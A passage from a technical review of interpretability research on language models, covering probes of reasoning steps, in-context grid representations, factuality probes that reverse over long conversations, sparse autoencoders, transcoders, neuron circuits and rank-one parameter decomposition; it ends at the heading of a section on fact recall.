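Recent reasoning models write out long solutions before they answer, and the same small words recur throughout. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (September 2026) used this repetition in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* to study whether a token's vector reflects the kind of reasoning step it belongs to. They collected solutions to mathematical problems from three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B. GPT-5 divided the solutions into spans and gave each one of eight labels, such as recalling a formula, breaking a problem into parts, deducing a consequence or doing arithmetic. The labels are approximate, since GPT-5 agreed with the human majority on 64 of the 84 spans that people also labelled.

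For each operation, Jeong and colleagues computed a direction that separated its spans from all the others, and scored new spans by how far their activations pointed along it. In Qwen3-8B, a span labeled with the operation outscored a span with a different label about 94 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A classifier given only the span's words scored 85 percent, and one given only its position in the solution scored 72 percent. Vocabulary and position therefore account for much of the signal in the activations, but not all of it.

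Comparing identical tokens controls for vocabulary more directly. The frequent tokens shared by deduction and decomposition spans were "a", "is", "of", "so", "that", "the" and "to". In Qwen3-8B, tokens from the two operations were largely intermixed in the early layers, separated in the middle-to-late layers, and became more mixed again at the end. This last change may occur because the final layers have to turn the vector into scores for the next token. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest this explanation for a similar late reversal in another measure.

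The directions reflect the kind of step the text expresses much more than whether the step is right. When Jeong and colleagues applied the same directions to solutions with wrong answers, spans with factual errors scored 95.5 percent on the same measure, and comparable spans without errors scored 97.1 percent.

To test where the information came from, they also reran the model on the same text but blocked the first token of a span from attending to the 30 tokens before it. The token's score for its own operation fell, and in one version of the test the fall was significant for five of the eight operations. As a control, they labelled passages of a Harry Potter novel as questions, assertions and so on, and the same masking produced no overall fall. This control is limited because the model's activations separated those labels only weakly even without masking.

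The masking experiment intervenes on the input to the representation, so it shows that the preceding text helps produce the separation. Showing that the separation makes the model deduce or recall would require changing the activations along these directions and looking at what the model writes next.

A prompt can also change a representation without making it more useful for the task. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, put the same texts after relevant instructions, instructions for unrelated tasks, and strings of random words. They trained probes to classify the texts from the activations. The prompts affected how well the probes did, but relevant instructions had no consistent advantage, and random words sometimes helped. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are small and had no training in following instructions, so current models may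 behave differently.

### Structures that exist only in the prompt

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, gave familiar words a role that the model could learn only from the prompt. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid, then took a random walk between adjacent squares and recorded the word on each square they visited. They gave Llama 3.1 8B only this list. A correct continuation is any word next to the last one on the grid.

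They averaged each word's activations over its latest occurrences and plotted the averages along their first two principal components, the two directions in which the averages varied most. With a long enough list, the plot for layer 26 resembled the grid. In a second experiment, the words lay on a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The two fruits were still close together in layer 6 but almost at opposite ends of the plot by layer 26.

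Park and colleagues measured the fit with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ |hᵢ − hⱼ|², summed over all pairs of words

Here hᵢ is the average vector of word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the two words are adjacent and 0 if they are not. The energy is low when adjacent words have similar vectors. It fell as the list grew, and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise steeply. (It would also be low if all the words had collapsed to one point, but the plots rule that out.)

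A model can represent a new structure without losing the old one. Its vectors for the days of the week already form a circle in calendar order. When Park and colleagues put the days on a ring in scrambled order, the first two principal components still showed the calendar order, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still continued the scrambled sequence well. So the most prominent pattern in a plot of activations is not always the one that matters for the answer.

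Park and colleagues concluded that the model had inferred a new meaning for each word. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* gives a simpler explanation. An induction circuit is a set of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. In a random walk on the grid, that token is always next to the current one, so the model can solve the task by copying it, without a map of the grid. Ablating the heads in these circuits made the model substantially worse at the task.

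The grid in the plots could then come from heads that copy information from one token to the next. The previous word in the list is always a neighbour on the grid, so the average vector of "apple" includes a little of each neighbour's vector, and each neighbour's vector includes a little of that of "apple". This makes the vectors of neighbouring words more similar. One round of this mixing, applied to random vectors, was enough to reproduce the grid-like plot. If this explanation is right, the geometry is a by-product of the computation and plays no part in finding the answer. However, Park and colleagues report a preliminary test in which changing activations along the plotted directions affected the model's predictions, so the question remains open.

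Copying exact pairs of words cannot fully explain the model's predictions either. Hosseini and colleagues gave Gemma 2 27B walks on a hidden grid. Each square stood for four related words, and the prompt showed one of the four at random. Even when certain pairs of words from adjacent squares were kept out of the prompt, the model favoured these unseen continuations over words from non-adjacent squares, though less strongly than in the ordinary condition. But the words on each square had similar meanings, so a copying mechanism that accepts near matches might produce the same result.

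Hosseini and colleagues mainly studied the path that activations trace from token to token. They measured the angle between successive steps, which is zero if the path is straight. In the middle layers, paths for the grid walks became straighter as the context grew, and natural text produced straighter paths than shuffled text. In prompts made of worked examples, such as countries followed by their capitals, the path also straightened over the fixed formatting between question and answer, but it did not change consistently over the answers, even when they were correct. A model can evidently learn from a prompt without the path straightening at the answers. The researchers did not manipulate straightness, so they could not test whether it helps with prediction.

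### Present but unused

Recordings can show that information is present in the activations and that it moves between layers, positions and prompts, but not that the model uses it. They also can't show whether differently worded questions depend on different weights; that takes experiments on recall. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation inert in a given context if an observer can decode it but it plays no causal part in the response, and deployable if it does play a part.

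They repeated the grid experiment with three sizes of Gemma 3 and with OLMo 2 13B, and varied where the walk appeared. In one condition, the walk was at the start of the model's own reply, and the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, so several formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The grid was about equally clear in the activations in both conditions, but the models reliably gave a valid next word in the first and struggled to do so in the second.

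Lepori and colleagues then set a task that required the models to use the layout. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule such as "two squares down", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. All the models struggled, reaching only about 40 percent accuracy even on the four-by-four grid, one of the easier settings. When the prompt instead listed the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75 percent, so applying the rule was not the main difficulty.

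The activations partly explain this. The words in the examples reflected the grid less well than the same words had during the walk, so some of the structure never reached the positions where the model had to use it. A model could also fail by having the structure at those positions and not using it, and the word "inert" covers both failures. Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning. They did better when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

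*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar gap, in ordinary prompts with worked examples, between what an observer can decode and what affects the model's output. In a typical prompt, each example gave a word after "Q:" and its antonym after "A:", and the prompt ended with a new word and an unanswered "A:". When Li and colleagues copied the activation at that final colon into a prompt without examples, the model could often perform the task there. In 12 of 14 simple tasks, the copied activation worked better when the original prompt had more examples, so a single position had gathered evidence from all of them.

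The same procedure almost always failed with the other formatting tokens, including the "Q", the "A" and the line break. But a linear probe could identify the task almost perfectly from most of these tokens once the prompt had given one full example. Differences in vocabulary between tasks may have made this easier, but accuracy stayed high for a group of tasks that shared a vocabulary. Activations at nearly every token thus contain information about the task, while a representation strong enough to set the task on its own appears just before the answer.

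These representations can also cover only part of a task. When a prompt asked for several different operations in a row, the vector from the colon usually supported only the first, and representations of the later ones appeared at the commas before their answers. Two counting tasks transferred poorly, although the models learned them well from examples. Li and colleagues mostly copied the vector from one layer at one position, which would miss a task representation spread over several layers or positions, so a failed transfer is weaker evidence than a successful one.

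### A factuality direction that flips

The difference between decoding and use matters in practice for probes that separate true from false statements. Such a probe could serve as a lie detector only if its output meant the same thing throughout a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly using the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B.

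They prepared yes/no questions, balanced so that "yes" was correct as often as "no", and had the model read each question with both answers. After "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", for instance, it read "No" in one run and "Yes" in another. They recorded the residual stream at the answer and trained a linear probe to separate factual from non-factual answers. The training questions were generic ones about basic science or the model's identity. They summarised the results with a margin score:

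margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)], summed over all questions q

where a⁺ is the factual answer, a⁻ is the other one, and φ is the probe's score before its conversion to a probability. To take invented numbers, a question contributes 5 if the factual answer scores 3 and the false one −2, and it contributes −5 if the scores are the other way round. A margin near zero would mean that the probe can no longer separate the answers overall. With a strongly negative margin the separation is still there, but the sign is wrong.

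Lampinen and colleagues began with a prompt in which the user declares "opposite day" and asks for false answers, followed by two examples. Without this prompt, the probe had separated true and false answers cleanly. The separation weakened after the declaration and reversed after the examples, so that false answers lay on the "factual" side. A direction for ethical answers, found the same way, also reversed.

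This suggested that the probe had not been detecting factuality itself. Post-training encourages models to answer truthfully, so the factual answer to an ordinary prompt is also the appropriate one, and the probe could have learned to detect appropriateness instead. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted it on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day prompts, which required a direction that stayed aligned with the facts even when the prompt called for a false answer.

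They then replayed two conversations to the model as though it had taken part in them. One, from earlier published research, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model came to describe the spiritual power of chakras and finally called itself a god. The refitted probe largely kept its separation on generic questions in both conversations. On questions about the topic of the conversation, however, its margin became negative. The model's own accuracy changed in much the same way:

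| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

The consciousness results depend on the assumption that the model has no subjective experience, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakras conversation is less open to that objection, and it changed the answers more.

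The flip was fairly consistent across the layers where the probe worked reliably in the first place. It also appeared when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation instead of receiving a script. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a truth-like direction without labelled answers, did not solve the problem. After a conversation, it often did worse than chance even on generic questions. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result, but it answered the consciousness questions at about chance even without a conversation, so the main test had no baseline. The evidence for flips in long conversations therefore comes from one model family and a few conversations.

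Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. They used a different direction, fitted at the token just before the answer to predict whether the answer will be "yes". Without a conversation, adding it made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, it made "no" more likely. On the consciousness questions, its effect was similar before and after. Steering with the same direction can therefore have opposite effects in different contexts, so a direction that works in one long conversation may not work in the next. Because the direction and the position were different, the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the factuality direction that flipped.

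### A changed belief or a role

Lampinen and colleagues think the model was representing what fitted the role it was playing, rather than changing its belief during the conversation. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker, whereas a belief in the usual sense would not normally reverse each time the speaker changed.

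A further test added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user asked for a review and the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin on chakra questions moved considerably back towards the factual side but did not become positive. The margin on generic questions shrank at the same time, which Lampinen and colleagues had not expected. The model's accuracy on generic questions hardly changed, so the probe's output can evidently change without a matching change in the model's answers.

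Stories had much less effect than conversations. After a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin on related questions barely moved. A story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the tested model's name shifted the margin more, but still far less than the conversations did. This fits the role-playing account, since a model that tells a story is not a character in it. But it is only weak evidence against the belief account, because a reader who updates beliefs sensibly would also discount a story labelled as fiction.

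The weights stayed fixed throughout, so a new conversation would start from the original state. If the model acquired a belief, it was temporary and depended on the text in its context. The role-playing account has a problem too. It would be easiest to accept if the model kept a stable record of the facts while playing the role, but the probe refitted to find such a record also flipped. Opposite day is only one way of separating facts from expected answers, though, and a probe trained on many different roles might do better.

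Two other studies suggest that the choice between belief and role may be too simple. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), giving a model a persona only partially shifts its internal representation of truth, and leaves it in a state neither plainly honest nor plainly deceptive. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a proposal by Ying and colleagues that models have a range of truth directions, from general to subject-specific, rather than a single universal one. If so, a conversation about chakras could reverse the answers on one subject without changing those on general science, which is roughly what Lampinen and colleagues observed.

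On present evidence, the role-playing account explains the rapid reversals better, but neither account has passed a causal test. In either case, the factuality direction does not do the same job across prompts, as a labelled module must. Its label was clear in short prompts but misleading after a few turns on the wrong topic. The same risk applies to the features that sparse autoencoders extract, because researchers usually assume that each feature keeps one meaning throughout a text.

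## Decomposition: splitting activations and weights into parts

Decomposition methods split a model's activations or weights into many parts, chosen so that only a few matter for any one token. They start without labels, unlike a probe, which finds a direction for a property chosen in advance. People or other language models then try to name each part from the text on which it is active. With the right parts, researchers could count how many an ability uses and check whether other abilities use them too. But a vector or matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, and even a simple decomposition may not correspond to anything the model does.

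### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on recorded activations while the language model's own weights stay fixed. Its first layer, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The second layer, the decoder, has a direction dᵢ for each feature and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

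x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here eᵢ, bᵢ, dᵢ and c are all learned. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, training minimises the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes active features. It multiplies each activation by the length of dᵢ because the network could otherwise reduce the penalty by making activations tiny and directions long.

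A single active feature illustrates the trade-off. If x is exactly a times a direction of length 1, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With a = 5 and λ = 1, the autoencoder minimizes its loss at f = 4.5, where the reduction in penalty outweighs the small error. If a is below λ/2, the best value is zero, so a faint feature drops out of the reconstruction.

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They used the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. After training, they counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

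| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Many had an obvious meaning. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others responded to brain science, sarcasm or errors in code, often in several languages. Changing the activation of such features while the model ran changed its output in ways that matched their labels.

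Templeton and colleagues describe their set of features as incomplete and say they lack a rigorous way to check whether the features capture the model's computations. They also found that a dictionary had to be larger to include features for rarer concepts. A dictionary may therefore have no feature for an obscure town even if the model stores information about it.

A larger dictionary can also split existing features into more specific combinations. Suppose the model represents "dog" and "written in French" along two directions at right angles, each with strength 1 in a French text about dogs. A dictionary with those two directions reconstructs the vector exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. A single direction halfway between them, for "dog in a French text", also reconstructs it exactly, but the penalty is only √2 λ, or about 1.41λ. An autoencoder with spare dictionary entries can therefore lower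 its loss by learning such combinations, whether or not the model treats them as units.

Feature splitting is the replacement of one broad feature by several narrow ones. Shi and colleagues note that an autoencoder can do this and still score well on the usual evaluations. This complicates questions about location, because the dictionary partly determines how many features respond to dogs, and therefore whether the model appears to keep "dog" in one place or in many.

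### Transcoders and the reuse of addition features

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's state at one point, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder imitates a step of the computation. It takes the input of an MLP block and is trained to produce the block's output through sparse features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses a version in which one feature can contribute to the outputs of several layers. This transcoder has 30 million features across all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model from Anthropic.

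They replaced the model's neurons with these features and traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt. In the trace for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin was also active. Because the trace describes the replacement model rather than Claude, they tested it by intervening in Claude itself. Suppressing the Texas features and activating California features from a similar prompt about Oakland changed the answer to "Sacramento".

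The replacement does not reproduce the original exactly. Lindsey and colleagues therefore add an error term wherever the two differ, recalculate it for each prompt, and copy the original attention patterns without explaining them. The error terms have no interpretation, so any computation that runs through them stays unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from these successes.

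The features for addition show why a part with a clear job may still be hard to assign to one ability. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes features that work like entries in a lookup table. One is active when the numbers to be added end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. The same kind of feature is also active in text with no explicit sum, such as a list of references. If volume 1 of a yearly journal appeared in 1960, volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, which again adds numbers ending in 9 and 6.

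Such a feature does the same job in both settings, so it is reasonable to name it after that job. But it isn't part of an arithmetic region, if that means a region that matters only for arithmetic questions. Removing it could also make the model worse at completing bibliographies, and a test made up of written sums would not detect that.

Interventions on features for familiar names give causal evidence of reuse. Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to decline questions about unfamiliar people. Lindsey and colleagues found features that suppress this tendency in a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. Activating them in a question about an unknown Michael Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport. Some of the same features were weakly active when the model credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a paper he had not written, and suppressing them strongly enough made it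 decline to answer. The interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, which suggests the features are only part of the mechanism.

### Dictionaries that stay near their random start

An autoencoder with tens of thousands of directions to choose from might pass many tests without having found the model's own features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues first examined this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) using artificial activations whose features they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features, made about 20 active at a time, and trained autoencoders with exactly 3,200 features.

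When all features were equally frequent, three of the four designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the true directions; one of the three matched 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, recovered 99.9 percent. Recovering them was hard but possible, since the compressed-sensing expression k log(n/k) comes to about 100 here, the same as the number of dimensions. With unequal frequencies, which are more realistic, TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other designs 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

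Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the second experiment compared autoencoders with each other instead. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One version kept every decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. If the usual tests measured whether an autoencoder had found real features, this version should have scored much worse than an ordinary one.

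| Test | Fully trained | Kept near the random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one attribute of an entity | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the second test, one language model wrote a description of each feature, and another used the description to distinguish text that activates the feature from text that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The goal of the editing test was, for example, to change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

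The restricted dictionary could still learn a good deal, however. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the width of this model, two random directions have a cosine similarity of around 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still turn far enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target.

A stricter, more informative version kept the decoder directions completely fixed. It explained 58 percent of the variance and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing, well below the trained dictionary. But it scored 0.70 on detecting a concept from one feature, the same as the trained dictionary at that setting. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among so many features, some will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders. A feature with a convincing description may still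 correspond to something in the model, but the description alone is weak evidence that it does.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because single neurons seemed too polysemantic to serve as units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons can work just as well as learned dictionaries when the aim is a small circuit. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

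Let m be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. Arora and colleagues estimated how much each unit contributed to m on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the units with the highest estimates as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs. The test ablates units by setting them to their average activation, and computes

faithfulness = [m(only the circuit intact) − m(all ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(all ablated)]

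completeness = [m(only the circuit ablated) − m(all ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(all ablated)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. For example, suppose m is 4 in the full model and 0 with every unit ablated. If m is 3.8 when only the circuit is left intact, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. If m is 0.2 when only the circuit is ablated, its completeness is 0.05.

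On average across four types of sentence, a circuit of about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons came close to perfect on both measures. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same quality, even though the comparison favoured them in one respect by letting an autoencoder's entire error vector count as a single unit.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because researchers measured the MLP block's output, after multiplication by W₂, instead of the neuron activations before it. Circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from coordinates of the output. Each active neuron adds a scaled column of W₂ to the output, so a single activation can change thousands of output coordinates.

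The size of the neuron circuits also depended on how contributions were estimated. With integrated gradients, a common technique that averages gradients over a series of intermediate activations, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than dictionary circuits. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to an estimation method that replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations. They evaluated the resulting circuits in the original model, so the approximation affected only which neurons they picked. They reached similar conclusions with two Gemma 2 models. For the question about Dallas, they found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state.

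These results weaken the case that one must train a dictionary to find compact circuits, but they don't show that the 200 neurons form a labelled module for agreement. The circuit is separable, but the test's metric, m, measures only the preference between two verb forms. The same neurons might also help with tenses, lists or computer code without affecting m. Finding out requires ablating them and measuring other abilities, or comparing the circuits of many abilities, as lesion studies do.

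The task is also narrower than subject-verb agreement as a whole. All the sentences follow a few templates, and ablated neurons keep their average activation over such sentences, so those averages can preserve whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The attention blocks also keep running when the circuit consists of MLP neurons. The 200 neurons are therefore sufficient to distinguish singular from plural, given everything else the model still provides.

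### Splitting the weights into rank-one pieces

Dictionaries and neuron circuits both describe activations, while any knowledge that persists between prompts has to be in the weights. Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

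Multiplying one of these pieces by an input x gives (v · x)u, so the piece measures the input along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. An ordinary neuron does this too, but in the learned pieces v can point in any direction, and there may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

The pieces are trained to meet four criteria. They have to add up to the original weights, with a remainder term for any gap. On any given input, as few pieces as possible should be necessary for the output. Any selection that includes the necessary pieces should reproduce the model's output. Finally, each piece should be simple, which Bushnaq and colleagues encourage by making it rank-one and adding a penalty on pieces that are necessary very often.

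To apply the second and third criteria, a separate network estimates the causal importance g of every piece at every token, from 0 to 1. The algorithm then multiplies each piece by a number between g and 1 and compares the output with the original. A piece with g = 1 stays unchanged, while one with g = 0 can be scaled down by any amount or removed. The earlier *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) chose these numbers at random and tested the approach on toy models. The new method also uses adversarial ablation, in which an optimiser searches for the combination of allowed numbers that damages the output most.

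Suppose two pieces add 3 and −3 to the score of some word. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all supposedly unnecessary pieces together would discard them both. Removing only one shifts the score by 3, and an adversarial search would find this. The adversarial test also rules out a trivial solution, in which the algorithm creates one piece for every training example and treats all the others as unnecessary for that example, because switching on some of the others would ruin the output.

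It also makes splitting less likely. In the same small model, transcoders with room for eight times as many features used nearly all of the extra room. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available rank-one pieces over the same eightfold range, the number in use hardly changed.

### Results from a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embedding. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces for its 24 weight matrices, and the decomposition used about 10,000. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1 percent, were necessary at any one token.

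The description loses some of the model's ability. The original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the pieces switched on and about 2.94 with only the necessary ones, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues report that replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features left it at the level of 10 percent of its training, though comparisons between such different models are rough.

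An adversarial search can also find combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose ablation greatly changes the model's predictions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and ablated models' predictions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an attacker can combine tiny amounts of interference from unused pieces into a large error, but they haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

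**Attention across heads.** One layer of this model has six attention heads, including one that attends mostly to the previous token. When Bushnaq and colleagues split that layer's query and key matrices into pieces, none of the pieces belonged to a single head. One query piece and one key piece together favoured recent tokens in several heads at once. Ablating that query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that normally attended to them, while ablating other query pieces made hardly any difference. Many language models have a head that attends mostly to the previous token, and researchers usually treat that head as the part responsible for this behaviour.

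The heads mostly write to different parts of the residual stream, so they seem to do different things with the tokens they attend to. The best-known previous-token head puts only about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, so it also does other things. The query piece, when paired with a different key piece, also directs attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks. So neither the head nor the query piece is a module for attending to the previous token, though the particular pairing of query and key piece comes closer.

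Another query piece was strongly active on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but was usually necessary only when the verb followed a word such as "it" or "there", as in "it is" or "there was". A query piece can affect attention only if there is a matching key earlier in the text. It can therefore be active but unused, just as information in activations can be present but unused, so a list of the words that activate a piece can give the wrong idea of what it does.

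After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces of the model behind this prediction in two ways, one of which found six pieces and the other 150. The six were enough when all the other pieces were removed completely, and the probability of "her" then rose to 0.895. They formed two paths. One carried the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and the other raised the score of pronouns after "lost".

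The six-piece circuit does better than the whole model, which suggests that it is missing something. Choosing the strengths of the pieces outside the circuit adversarially cut the answer's probability to less than 0.0005. When the search included such attacks, it kept 150 pieces, and the probability under attack was 0.443. The six pieces can produce the answer, but other pieces normally suppress competing answers or cancel one another out. For "The prince lost", the stricter search kept 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 from the first sentence at the same positions.

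Bushnaq and colleagues expect this problem wherever researchers test a circuit by removing everything else at once. The agreement circuit in Llama was tested this way, but its completeness score offers some protection, because ablating the 200 neurons in an otherwise intact model removed nearly all of the preference. Nobody has yet shown how many neurons the circuit would need under adversarial ablation.

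Even the rank-one pieces are not always specific. One piece on the path for "princess" was necessary for female names and text about women, and also in various other contexts, many of them scientific. Some pieces seemed to serve two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input pointed along v or opposite to it.

If a piece does what its label suggests, changing it should change the model's behavior predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiling face. They kept its reading direction v and replaced its writing direction u so that it raised the score of the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, while colons in ordinary text mostly kept their usual continuations.

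For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained small add-on matrices to produce the same change with as few side effects as possible. With 947 training examples, these beat the manual edit on nearby text and on text in general. With only ten, they did better on nearby text but worse in general. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked emoticons because a few pieces seemed to handle them exclusively, so the edit is a proof of concept for an unusually favourable case. Changing one piece was enough, although five others in the same matrix also responded to emoticons.

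We can learn only a limited amount about larger models from one this small. Much of its capacity seems to go into tasks such as closing brackets, perhaps because this is one of the few it can do well. It also has only four layers over which to spread its computation. Bushnaq and colleagues hadn't yet applied the method to a larger model, and they studied only a handful of prompts in detail.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, had used the older method with random ablation on GPT-2 small, which is nearly twice the size, but only for two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active pieces. Suppressing two in the first MLP block, linked to Bryant's first and last names, lowered the probability of "basketball", and suppressing one linked to "Woods" lowered that of "golf". Each change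 had little effect on the prediction for the other athlete.

Christensen and Smith suggest they may have found where the model stores these facts. The model could also have lost its ability to recognise the names, which would leave it unable to give the sport or anything else about the person. They point out that it still named Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous golfer, but that question doesn't require it to recognise his name. Asking for Woods's nationality or age would better distinguish the two explanations.

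### How the choice of units affects the answer

The same function can look compact or spread out depending on the units in which one counts.

| Function | Units and test | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a singular or plural verb | MLP neurons | about 200 |
| Choosing a singular or plural verb | coordinates of MLP outputs | circuits about 100 times larger |
| Attending to the previous token | attention heads | at least five of the six in the layer |
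| Attending to the previous token | rank-one pieces | one query piece and one key piece |
| Predicting "her" for the princess | rank-one pieces, all others removed | 6 |
| Predicting "her" for the princess | rank-one pieces, adversarial ablation | 150 |

In the first two pairs of rows, the units differ but the function is the same. In the last pair, only the test differs. The description "distributed" is therefore incomplete without the units the function is distributed over and the test used to decide which units it needs.

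Some units are better than others, because one can make almost any function look compact by defining a unit to fit it. For example, the average difference between a model's activations on singular and plural subjects is a single direction, and calling that direction a unit would reduce number agreement to one part. Training a dictionary or a set of rank-one pieces to be sparse has a milder version of the same problem, since the training favours compact descriptions whether or not the model is organised that way. Neurons are less prone to this problem because the architecture fixes them in advance. This makes the 200-neuron circuit more surprising than a dictionary circuit of the same size, although the researchers still chose the neurons to suit the task.

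Comparisons between functions are more reliable when they use the same units. In the small transformer, the query piece for "it is" and "there was" has most of its weight in two of the six heads, whereas the one for recent tokens has substantial weight in several. Measured by heads, the first is more localized. But a compact part may still be needed on many tokens. The query piece for recent tokens is a single unit in this decomposition, and it was necessary on 96.7 percent of all tokens.

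## Interventions on recall: tracing how a single fact is retrieved

Given the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a capable language model predicts "German". Researchers describe such a fact as a triple of a subject (Angela Merkel), a relation (mother tongue) and an attribute (German). Single facts are convenient for testing localization because the answer is often one token, so an experimenter can disturb part of the model and check whether it still predicts that token.

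### The standard account

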